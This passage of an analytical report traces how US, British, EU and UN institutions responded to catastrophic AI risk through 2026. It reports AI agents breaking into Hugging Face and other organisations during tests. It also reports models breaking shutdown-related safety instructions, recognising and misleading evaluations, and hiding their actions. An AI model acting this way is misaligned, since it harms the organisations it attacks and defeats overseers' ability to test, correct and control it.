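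Lieu and Moran were both already on the January list, so the break-in did not change their minds, but it gave them an occasion to act. A letter of 10 August is better evidence that it changed minds. In it, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) asked the Speaker of the House to summon the heads of the largest AI companies. They cited the OpenAI attack and three incidents in which Anthropic's models had broken into other organisations during tests without the company noticing for months. They wrote that Congress had "completely failed to respond". None of the 19 signatories, all Democrats, had been on the January list. Some may have been worried earlier without the blogger's models detecting it, and the letter also complained about job losses.

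One of them, Greg Casar, then joined Senator Bernie Sanders in proposing to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders cited the Hugging Face attack when he announced the bill in September. He also said that the companies' own leaders admitted they were losing control, so his argument used both an incident and the word of industry leaders. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) points out that the bill would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. By November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

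The Senate's leaders moved after a different event, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in early September. Within days, Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, was negotiating a safety bill with two Republicans, Ted Cruz and the majority leader, John Thune. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) cites sources who said that Coxon's resignation was a large part of the reason. But OpenAI was also lobbying Congress that week for mandatory national safety requirements, and the break-in had happened less than two months earlier. Coxon's warning might have had much less effect without the break-in.

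The draft was fairly strong. It would have given developers a "duty of care", and senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The law would have let the government block unsafe models, but it would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

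The talks lost momentum quickly:

- 10 September: Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported that senators might introduce the bill the following week.
- 15 September: Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on a bill of their own, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The same day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president still opposed to regulation.
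- 16 September: the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut", wrote Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*.
- 29 September: the talks had stalled, as Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported.

### The White House acts without Congress

The Trump administration opposed regulation, but before the break-in it had already taken the most forceful federal action against particular AI models. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary arrangement, expressly not a licence, in which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and it did not let them return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited a release at the government's request.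 Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

Lieu linked the withdrawal to the models' ability to hack computers. If that was the reason, officials were responding to evidence of what AI could do, without waiting for an attack or a new law. This resembles the cases in which institutions stretched an old power to meet an emergency. But hacking is a familiar security threat, so the response does not show that the administration feared AI acting on its own. The White House kept the details of the arrangement secret, which made it hard for outsiders to judge. In September, more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the details, and one group sued.

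On 29 September, the day of the report that the Senate talks had stalled, Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that the administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence", so the accord's title does not mean that the signatories were worried about superintelligence. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. Officials were also due to have minimum standards for the companies' internal controls by the end of January. These are real commitments, but they are not legally binding.

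### Three states with binding laws

California, New York and Illinois went further. California's main law on the most advanced AI, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour reporting deadline and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, which start in 2028 (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). In 2026 California also passed two laws on independent safety assessments and the registration of AI auditors (LaCasse).

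These laws mostly require companies to make disclosures and run checks, and none bans a dangerous system. But they are binding, and California and New York passed their main laws in 2025, before the Hugging Face attack became known.

State legislators had the same evidence as Congress and had heard the same experts, so the difference probably comes from politics and procedure. In all three states, Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office, whereas most bills in the US Senate need 60 of 100 votes. States also have no foreign policy, so their legislators had less reason to think about China. Most states have passed nothing similar, though, so these three may only show what a favourable legislature can do.

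### Which events moved politicians furthest

By early December 2026, Congress had passed no law requiring AI developers to prevent a catastrophe. It had created the Pentagon's steering committee on advanced AI, and the nanotechnology act of 2003 still contained a clause about superhuman AI. Congress could legislate on AI when the harm was familiar. In 2025 it criminalized publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including fakes made with AI.

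| Event | Federal response | How far it got by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings from Musk and others, 2014–16 | White House report, 2016 | Formal assessment |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Senate hearings and executive order, 2023 | Binding reporting rule, revoked in 2025 |
| Models with strong hacking abilities, 2026 | Export controls, June 2026 | Two models withdrawn for 19 days |
| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | Kill Switch Act, letter from 19 House members | Bills in Congress |
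| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | Talks among Senate leaders | Stalled |
| Midterm elections, November 2026 | Plans for the next Congress | Too early to judge |

The events listed separately in the table overlapped. The September accord followed both the break-in and Coxon's resignation, and either could have prompted it. The elections were influencing Congress well before November, since every House member faced voters that autumn.

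With that caution, new AI abilities seem to have had the largest effect on the federal government, because both of its binding actions followed them. The executive branch took both actions, since it could use powers it already had. The break-in led to bills faster than any earlier event. Coxon's resignation reached more powerful senators than the break-in had, but by the end of September it had led to fewer formal measures.

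Voters are the hardest influence to judge. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91 percent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI. Such agreement gives politicians a reason to act, but the figure does not show whether people were thinking of extinction, fraud or their children's use of chatbots. Before the election, Foster said that AI was often the first thing voters raised with him, and afterward Sanders said that it had been a major campaign issue across the country. Both already wanted strong laws, so they are not neutral sources.

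Before the election, House Democrats were planning to set up a special committee on AI, with the power to compel testimony, if they won the chamber. It would give one group of members clear responsibility for the subject for the first time. LaCasse reports that its most likely opponents included other Democrats on the committees that already oversaw parts of AI.

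## The British, European and other parliaments: the same evidence at a different pace

Politicians in London and Brussels tried the same chatbots as members of Congress, heard the same scientists and read about the same break-in at Hugging Face. They responded at different times and in different ways, which the evidence alone can't explain. Britain acknowledged the danger early and spent money studying it, but by December 2026 it still had no law specific to AI. The European Union had passed one in 2024, although it had started drafting the rules to deal with other problems.

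### Britain hears the argument, 2016 to 2021

In May 2016 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee began taking evidence on robotics and AI. Its *Oral evidence* (2016) shows that the chair, Nicola Blackwood, opened by recalling Elon Musk's remark that developing AI was like "summoning the demon". Nick Jennings, for the Royal Society, replied that general AI was "an extremely long way away". When the discussion drifted to science fiction, Blackwood asked to "draw us back from the apocalyptic abyss".

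Owen Cotton-Barratt of Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, who was on the next panel, told the MPs that experts on average put the chance of human-level AI by 2040 to 2050 at 50 percent, and perhaps 10 percent in the 2020s. He thought Britain led the world in studying the consequences. But when Blackwood asked what legislators should do, he said it was too early for definitive answers to the long-term questions and that legislators should not try to write any. He asked only that rules for existing systems should still work if AI became much more capable. Since the best-informed witness did not call for legislation, Parliament can hardly be accused of ignoring such a call from him.

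That autumn, the Science and Technology Committee's report *Robotics and artificial intelligence* discussed safety mainly as a matter of checking that systems worked as intended and could explain their decisions. It came closest to discussing loss of control when it mentioned research by Google DeepMind and Oxford on interrupting an AI system without the system learning to avoid interruption. According to HSF Kramer's *Back to the future* (2016), the committee proposed a standing commission to develop principles for governing AI. Business Insider's *The UK is totally unprepared for our robot future, MPs warn* quoted the committee's acting chair, Tania Mathias, as saying it was "too soon to set down sector-wide regulations".

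A House of Lords committee on AI, chaired by the Liberal Democrat Tim Clement-Jones, considered superintelligence more directly in April 2018. It concluded that the real risks of AI were more mundane, though still pressing, and that general AI-specific regulation would be inappropriate at that stage. But it proposed a code of principles, including one that no AI should have the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive people.

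The sentence about "non-aligned" AGI in the government's 2021 AI strategy went further, but no programme followed from it.

### The 2023 turn

In April 2023 the British government set aside £100 million for a taskforce on the large models behind systems like ChatGPT. It first described the taskforce largely as a way to build the country's AI capability, but over the summer its work focused increasingly on safety. In November Rishi Sunak hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration with the European Union. They wrote that substantial risks might come from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". At the summit Sunak launched the AI Safety Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, to test models and study how to make them safer.

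The countries at the summit also commissioned an international scientific report on AI safety, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. A House of Lords Library briefing explains the report's distinction between two ways of losing control. In the passive kind, people stop supervising AI properly because they trust it too much, cannot follow its decisions, or face competitors who have automated more. In the active kind, the AI itself undermines supervision, for example by hiding what it can do. The January 2025 edition found general agreement that existing systems could not undermine human control, but disagreement about when, if ever, future systems would.

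Within a year, Britain had gone from mentioning the risk to formally assessing it and committing money and staff. But developers gave the institute access to their models voluntarily.

### Committees pull back

Two parliamentary committees were less alarmed than Sunak. One, the Lords Communications and Digital Committee, complained in February 2024 that the government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. The committee thought existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years and highly likely not to within ten. The three years run until February 2027, and the forecast has not failed so far. The committee had assessed the danger and judged it distant, rather than neglecting it.

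In May 2024 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee also gave most of its attention to more immediate problems, such as bias and the difficulty of explaining what a model does. But it wanted the next government to be ready to legislate if regulators' existing powers weren't enough, and to name any developers that refused to let the AI Safety Institute test their models before release.

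Labour won the July 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the few companies developing the most powerful models, but the bill never appeared. According to the Lords Library, a minister was still "refining" the proposals in March 2025, a press report that June described a larger bill in the next parliamentary session, and the technology secretary said in December that she was thinking more about specific areas than one big bill. The government also renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

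In October 2025 the head of a more cautious institution, the domestic security service MI5, raised the possibility that AI systems acting on their own might one day "evade human oversight and control". Ken McCallum said he was not forecasting a Hollywood film, but that it would be "reckless to ignore" AI's potential to cause harm. MI5 deals with spies and terrorists, so he was stretching its mandate to cover a danger with no human enemy, before any disaster had forced him to.

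### The Lords debates of January 2026

Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, used McCallum's warning to obtain a short debate on 8 January. He asked ministers to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban (Hansard, 2026). He also recalled raising his concerns in the Lords in his twenties, after reading a book by an Oxford astrophysicist.

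Several peers agreed with much of this. Two of them cited the 2023 extinction statement, as Fairfax had, and others quoted Geoffrey Hinton or executives of Anthropic, so it clearly mattered to them who was giving the warnings. But Fairfax thanked ControlAI, a group that campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, for help with his speech, and another peer relied on its briefings. The debate is therefore weaker evidence of spontaneous concern than the number of worried speakers suggests. Some of the others turned to more familiar subjects. Baroness Kidron talked about dependence on American technology companies, and Baroness Bennett, who was sceptical about AGI, talked about power cuts.

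Lord Leong, replying for the government, said that most AI should be regulated "at the point of use". Hospitals, banks and employers would answer to their existing regulators for how they used it. Clement-Jones asked whether this exempted the developers of general AI from regulation. In 2018 his committee had thought it too early for a general law on AI, but he now wanted binding legislation before AGI arrived.

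Baroness Harding suggested copying the Warnock committee, which examined human embryo research between 1982 and 1984. It recommended a 14-day limit on keeping embryos in the laboratory when, Harding said, scientists could keep them alive for only a couple of days. Britain thus had its own example of setting a limit before a technology reached it. Jennings had recommended the same model to MPs in 2016. When a peer raised Warnock again on 26 January, according to Westminster Brief, the minister answered by praising the work of the AI Security Institute.

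### Burnham's statement

By the autumn, committees were asking for much more. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for new legislation, mainly because of discrimination, privacy and the lack of remedies for people harmed. On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in Britain's arrangements. The government had no statutory power to examine models, no compulsory reporting of incidents and no power to halt a dangerous release.

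On 30 November Andy Burnham, prime minister since July, told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" at which AI could improve itself without human direction. He relied on a briefing from the AI Security Institute's two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes their warning that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. They also said they remained highly uncertain. Burnham called it "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown in importance since he took office.

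In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Burnham responded that he would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI and use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human control, openness about risks, independent checks and beneficial use. The Budget had added £500 million for testing advanced AI and for cyber defence, including protection for schools and hospitals. But Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wanted international principles before a national AI bill, and that the government had no timetable for the bill.

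| Date | British response | Level |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Commons inquiry on robotics and AI | Mention |
| 2018 | Lords report sets superintelligence aside | Mention |
| 2021 | Sentence in the national AI strategy | Mention |
| 2023 | Bletchley summit and AI Safety Institute | Money and staff |
| 2024 | Lords and Commons reports | Formal assessment |
| 2025 | International safety report | Formal assessment |
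| 2025 | MI5 director's warning | Mention |
| January 2026 | Lords debates | Mention |
| November 2026 | Burnham's statement and new funding | Money and staff |

### How Europe came to regulate general-purpose AI

In May 2016, the month of the Commons hearing, Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a resolution on civil law for robots. The draft warned that AI might surpass human intellect within a few decades and, if people were unprepared, threaten their control over it and perhaps the survival of the species. Parliament removed this warning from the version it adopted in February 2017, keeping only a remark that AI could surpass human intellect in the long term. Most of the resolution was about who should pay when a robot causes damage, a question that civil law could answer.

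The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. It followed the approach the EU already used for products such as toys, lifts and medical devices:

1. The maker states what the product is for.
2. The law assigns that purpose to a level of risk.
3. If the risk is high, the maker has to test and document the product before selling it.
4. Authorities watch the market and can order a dangerous product off it.

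Assigning risk by purpose works well for software that sorts job applications, because it is clear what the software is for and whom it might harm. But a model that can write poems, computer code or instructions for making a poison has no single purpose, so the law cannot assign it a level of risk that way. The argument about loss of control also concerns what a system can do, whatever its maker intended.

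European governments had noticed the gap before ChatGPT's release. Their joint position of December 2022, adopted six days after the release but drafted over many months, covered general-purpose AI but left the details for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament added duties for the developers of large models. That November France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on such models, partly to protect young European AI companies. The compromise, reached in December, was a separate chapter with stricter duties for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk".

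The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can add others. It legally requires developers to test these models, including by trying to make them misbehave. Developers must also reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A code of practice published under the Act in July 2025 names loss of control, a danger that Parliament had cut from its 2017 resolution, as one of the risks that companies must assess.

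The product-safety approach still limits what the Act covers. Most duties begin when a company puts a model on the European market, and the Act exempts military uses and much pre-release research. Models can cause harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. The British business committee listed weak controls on training and internal use among its ten gaps. Britain has yet to legislate on this problem, and the EU's law does not fully solve it.

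The duties on general-purpose models were a late addition to the law but took effect before much of the rest of it. They have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026, which is too recent to show how firmly it will enforce the law. In November 2025 it proposed postponing many of the rules on high-risk uses, which had been due in August 2026.

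### Why Britain acknowledged the risk early and legislated late

Research centres in Oxford and Cambridge gave British politicians easy access to the argument, which probably helps to explain the 2016 evidence and the unusual sentence of 2021. But a politician could take up the idea without a centre nearby, since Delvaux's draft contained a stronger warning than anything the Commons committee wrote in 2016. And the Oxford witness advised against trying to settle the long-term questions in law.

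A British prime minister can also act quickly. Sunak moved fast in 2023 because he needed no new law to create an institute or invite governments to a summit. The lack of an AI law is harder to explain, because Labour had a large majority after 2024 and could have passed the bill it had promised. The EU legislated first, even though it needed agreement between its Parliament and 27 governments.

The advisers inside government made a clear difference in 2026. Burnham could rely on the institute's own judgement, whereas many of the peers in January had quoted famous scientists and company heads. That fits the prediction that institutions with technical staff depend less on outside messengers. But the institute may also have made a law seem less urgent. Ministers repeatedly pointed to its work when peers asked about legislation, although the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee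 observed that it is not a regulator.

The hope of economic gains from AI best explains the delay. The British government's 2023 plan for AI promised to avoid stifling innovation. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that the government had focused on AI's benefits for growth, though it credited the government with important steps on national security. Ministers were also trying to attract American AI companies, and the Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed the AI bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. Yet France, Germany and Italy had similar hopes, which weakened the European law but did not prevent it.

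The difference may have arisen simply because the EU already had a bill in progress when ChatGPT appeared. Negotiators could add a chapter to it, whereas British ministers would have had to start a new law and defend it against their own growth policy. The EU also has broad powers over its single market and a relatively small budget, so it usually relies on regulation. Britain used money, experts and diplomacy, which its executive could deploy at once. This supports a modified version of the mandate view, since both institutions took up the danger but handled it with their customary powers.

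### Jobs in 33 parliaments

Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, looked for a similar translation on a much larger scale. To study how politicians talk about AI and work, they collected about 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A search for AI-related words in many languages produced 19,411 speeches. A language model then picked out 5,317 that connected AI with work and labelled the threats, opportunities and policies in them. Its labels for whether a speech was relevant matched the lead human coder's in about 98 percent of cases.

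AI's share of all speeches rose from 1.06 percent in 2023 to 1.70 percent in early 2026. The share of those AI speeches that concerned work rose from 18.0 to 33.8 percent. Job and income loss made up 53.1 percent of the threat content:

| Threat in speeches about AI and work | Share |
|---|---|
| Losing jobs or income | 53.1% |
| Control in the workplace | 19.5% |
| Falling behind in the AI economy | 14.8% |
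| Gaps in skills | 12.5% |

These shares come from an exploratory part of the study, in which software grouped summaries of the speeches by similarity and people named the groups. They are less reliable than the main labels. More importantly, the 53.1 percent describes only speeches about work, so it cannot show that legislators care more about unemployment than about catastrophe. A speech that warned of extinction without mentioning jobs would not appear in the table. About two thirds of the AI speeches in 2026 were not about work, and the study did not sort those by type of danger. The study also covers only lower houses and single-chamber parliaments, which leaves out the Lords debates of January 2026.

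The study can show how legislators already talk about AI. "Control" in these speeches usually meant an employer's power to watch and direct workers through software, whereas McCallum and Burnham meant people's power over the AI. Slow adoption of AI also counted as a threat. Of the policy responses, 55.2 percent were about encouraging or investing in AI and 21.8 percent were about regulating or restricting it. Governing parties were more favourable to AI than opposition parties, even after allowing for ideology. Labour fits that pattern, having promised binding rules in its manifesto and then delayed them in office.

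Researchers could test translation directly using the same 19,411 speeches. They could label every warning about extinction or loss of control, then check whether the next speakers answered it or moved on to jobs, as Senator Blumenthal did when he read out Sam Altman's warning in 2023. If speakers usually moved on, even after the incidents of 2026, that would be good evidence that the danger stayed off the agenda partly because of legislators' habits of thought, and not only because the evidence for it was weak.

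## The United Nations: a global mandate without power to act

Unlike a national parliament, the United Nations cannot reasonably treat a danger to the whole world as only partly its business. Governments founded it in 1945 to deal with threats that no country could handle alone, and its General Assembly may discuss almost any of them. Yet its members, who began talks on one use of AI in 2014, did not create a permanent body to study the technology's wider dangers until August 2025. This delay suggests that narrow mandates were not the main reason institutions neglected catastrophic AI risk.

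### How an issue moves through the UN

An issue normally goes through four stages:

1. A member state or the secretary-general raises it.
2. States pass a resolution giving some body a mandate to deal with it.
3. That body reports back.
4. States decide what to do about the report.

Even a small country can bring an issue to the UN General Assembly, as Malta did with climate change in 1988. Getting binding rules is much harder, because the Assembly can only make recommendations to governments. The Security Council can give orders to every member, and in 2004 it told all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from terrorists. But any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, including the United States and China, where most of the leading AI companies are based. So the Council could in principle impose rules on AI, but either of the two countries it would most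 need to restrain could block them.

### Weapons first

In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, asked states to suspend work on robots that could choose and kill targets by themselves. Governments took up the matter under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and incendiary bombs, and held the first talks in Geneva in May 2014.

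Autonomous weapons became the UN's main AI subject because they fit its existing procedures. A weapons treaty was already in place, and its members had used it in 1995 to ban lasers designed to blind people before any army had fielded them widely. The law of war also raised a clear question about who is responsible for an unlawful killing when no person chose the target. Countries could take up the subject without believing that machines would one day outthink people.

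The UN talks on autonomous weapons are some evidence against the view that institutions were waiting for evidence, because fully autonomous weapons hardly existed in 2014. But diplomats were already familiar with weapons killing the wrong people, and they had no comparable experience of an AI system resisting correction. For most of the next decade, "human control" at the UN meant a commander's control over a weapon, roughly as it had in the Pentagon's 2012 directive.

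The talks have produced little. The treaty's members decide by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. In 2019 they endorsed 11 non-binding guiding principles. António Guterres, the secretary-general, later asked for a treaty by 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that he was still calling for controls in July 2026.

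In October 2015, Bostrom and the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, presented the argument about superintelligence to diplomats at UN headquarters. Georgia and the UN's crime research institute organised the event, which also covered chemical, biological and nuclear risks. It was a side meeting with no resolution to vote on, and no state took the argument further. The crime research institute later opened a centre for AI and robotics in The Hague, but the centre has worked largely with police forces.

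In September 2021 Guterres published *Our Common Agenda*, his proposals for reforming international cooperation. He asked governments to pay more attention to existential risks and offered them regular reports on global dangers. He drew little connection between these risks and AI, which he discussed mostly in other passages, as a technology that states should regulate in line with shared values. He suggested doing this through a "Global Digital Compact".

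### From the Security Council to the Global Digital Compact

In June 2023, two weeks after the statement on extinction risk, Guterres told reporters that the world had to take such warnings seriously. On 18 July the Security Council, chaired that month by Britain, held its first meeting on AI.

Yi Zeng, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences who had signed the statement, spoke most directly about human extinction, telling the Council that AI carried a risk of it in both the near and the long term. Guterres mentioned that AI's own creators had warned of catastrophic and existential risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, talked more about how unpredictable AI systems were and how poorly anyone could test them. Russia questioned whether the Council was the right place for the discussion. The meeting ended without a resolution or an agreed statement.

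In October, Guterres appointed an advisory body of 39 people, which he could do without a vote. Its members included Zeng and Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and investor who has funded a lot of work on existential risk. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the body's final report of September 2024, made seven recommendations, including a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year and a fund for poorer countries. The body also considered an international agency with powers to inspect and enforce. It did not recommend one at that point, but thought states might need one if the risks became more serious.

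Days later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement in which they promised to create the panel and hold the dialogue. Working out the details took another 11 months. According to *Artificial Intelligence*, from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the president of the Assembly asked the Spanish and Costa Rican ambassadors in November 2024 to lead the negotiations.

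### The scientific panel

The Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025, without a vote. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set its rules:

- It has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer.
- Members must disclose conflicts of interest.
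- They review existing research and publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with shorter briefs when they think them necessary.
- They may not deal with military AI.
- UN staff support them within existing resources, and states, companies and foundations may contribute money.

An AI system that escaped control might well belong to an army, but the ban on military subjects prevents the panel from studying that case, and the talks in Geneva cover only weapons. The funding rule leaves the panel without a budget of its own, so it can't easily avoid complaints about its donors. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Critics had made much the same complaint about the privately funded fellows in Congress.

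The panel's opponents did not force a vote until February 2026, when the Assembly had to appoint the members. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, 117 states voted in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, voted against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian nominee. The other 72 members did not vote. According to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, American allies in Europe and Asia sided with Russia and China.

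The American delegate called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN to concentrate on core missions such as peace and security. Officials elsewhere had given little thought to the risk falling outside their institutions' mandates, but the United States used the limits of the UN's mandate to argue for keeping it out. The argument was odd in one respect, because the Assembly had already barred the panel from the part of AI closest to peace and security.

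### What the panel wrote about human control

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than five months after its members' terms began. Its two chairs were Yoshua Bengio, who had played down the danger a decade earlier, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The panel wrote, "Reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking." It reported that AI systems in laboratory tests had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down. It also explained that passing a test was weak reassurance, because leading models can increasingly recognise when they are being tested and can mislead the testers. A model that hides its abilities or intentions without being detected can manipulate the evaluation meant to catch it. Early writers had made a very similar argument,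 that a dangerous AI might behave well while it was weak.

The panel also doubted the usual remedy, keeping a person in charge. It wrote that a human reviewer "does not automatically improve outcomes", whether at the end of a process or at every step. People are more useful where a task is uncertain, depends heavily on context or involves ethical judgement. Nobody has yet made oversight measurable, with clear expectations about when people should step in and whether they can reverse what an AI agent has done. Developers reportedly use AI to write 75 percent of their new code. Some forecasters expect this to speed up progress, which would make losing control more likely.

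Governments therefore face what the panel called an evidence dilemma. They cannot decide well without evidence, but by the time they have it, "it might be too late" to act. Yudkowsky and his colleagues had made a similar argument in 2010. By 2026, government-appointed scientists were presenting this reasoning to every member state.

Still, loss of control is one of many subjects in the report. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sorted its findings into seven domains and put most of its material on control under security and governance. The report also discusses jobs, languages, deepfakes and children's rights at length. Members broadly agreed with the report, though not necessarily with every point. The chairs went further in the panel's press release, where Ressa described the risks to societies, to security and "to our species" as too high.

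The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had planned its first briefs on subjects such as the environment and child safety. Then, on 21 September, just under ten weeks after Hugging Face described a break-in by OpenAI's agents, the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) announced a brief on losing human control. Bengio said that researchers had long identified three conditions for loss of control: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and surroundings that allow it. He said all three had now occurred together in a real system.

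The panel concluded that people had neglected basic computer security and, more worryingly, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat its uncertainty about this as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

### Two days in Geneva

Governments met for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 3,000 people attended, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers. One of the two chairs, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, hoped the meeting would spark AI's "San Francisco moment", according to ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. States signed the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945.

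The outcome was a summary written by the chairs, which binds nobody. It identified four areas of emerging agreement, listed in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

- AI could do a great deal for development if governments weigh its opportunities against its risks.
- Gaps in computing power, skills and infrastructure decide which countries benefit.
- Governments and companies must protect human rights, especially those of children.
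- No government or company can govern AI alone.

Loss of control is not one of the four, although the panel had presented its findings at the meeting and one of the themed sessions covered human oversight. This is partly because OpenAI's agent escaped less than a week after the Dialogue closed, so the delegates had seen only laboratory evidence and earlier incidents.

| UN step | Where it had stopped by December 2026 |
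|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons talks, from 2014 | Non-binding principles in 2019 |
| Bostrom and Tegmark's talks, 2015 | No resolution |
| *Our Common Agenda*, 2021 | Proposals, some of which went into the Compact |
| Security Council meeting, July 2023 | No resolution or agreed statement |
| Advisory body's report, September 2024 | States took up the panel and the dialogue, but not an agency |
| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Non-binding promises |
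| Scientific panel, 2025–26 | Preliminary report and a brief |
| Geneva dialogue, July 2026 | Chairs' summary |

### Who held the UN back?

The UN's dependence on member states, which its defenders usually cite, only partly explains its slowness. The secretary-general cannot pass a resolution, and no government seems to have asked the General Assembly to consider loss of control over AI before 2023, but this mostly raises the question of why governments were slow too. The secretary-general can also raise an issue or appoint advisers without waiting for a vote. Guterres did both in 2023 and could have done so earlier.

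Developing countries had other priorities. In August 2025 their main negotiating bloc, the Group of 77 and China, told the Assembly that its flexibility in the talks should not obscure its need for "robust capacity-building", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Tanner and colleagues report that in the more than 1,500 written submissions made before Geneva, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most others put safety first.

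That ranking covers governments as a whole, so it does not show what developing countries thought. Putting safety second also does not mean dismissing it, and the priority is reasonable for a country without an AI industry. The panel reported that a quarter of the world's people were still offline, and that the United States and China had about 90 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters. A minister in a poor country can improve internet access but has almost no influence over how a Californian company trains its models. Tammsaar told Kawamori, in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’*, that developing countries feared falling too far behind to catch up.

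Resistance from the great powers explains the limits of the UN's efforts better than their late start. Before 2023, Washington and Beijing had almost no proposals on catastrophic AI risk to resist. American opposition is also recent. In March 2024 the United States sponsored the Assembly's first general resolution on AI, which passed without a vote, but two years later it voted against appointing a panel of scientists. It still sent a White House adviser to Geneva, who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

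China voted for the panel but urged it to make capacity-building a "core issue". It has also been building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, whose founding agreement 29 countries signed in July 2026. That September, the United States and China set up a bilateral channel for reporting AI incidents. This fits Nathan Sears's argument that only the great powers, acting together, can deal with a threat to all of humanity. Policy specialists at a July discussion, summarised by Tanner and colleagues, doubted that the Assembly would achieve much that autumn unless the two countries cooperated on specific problems.

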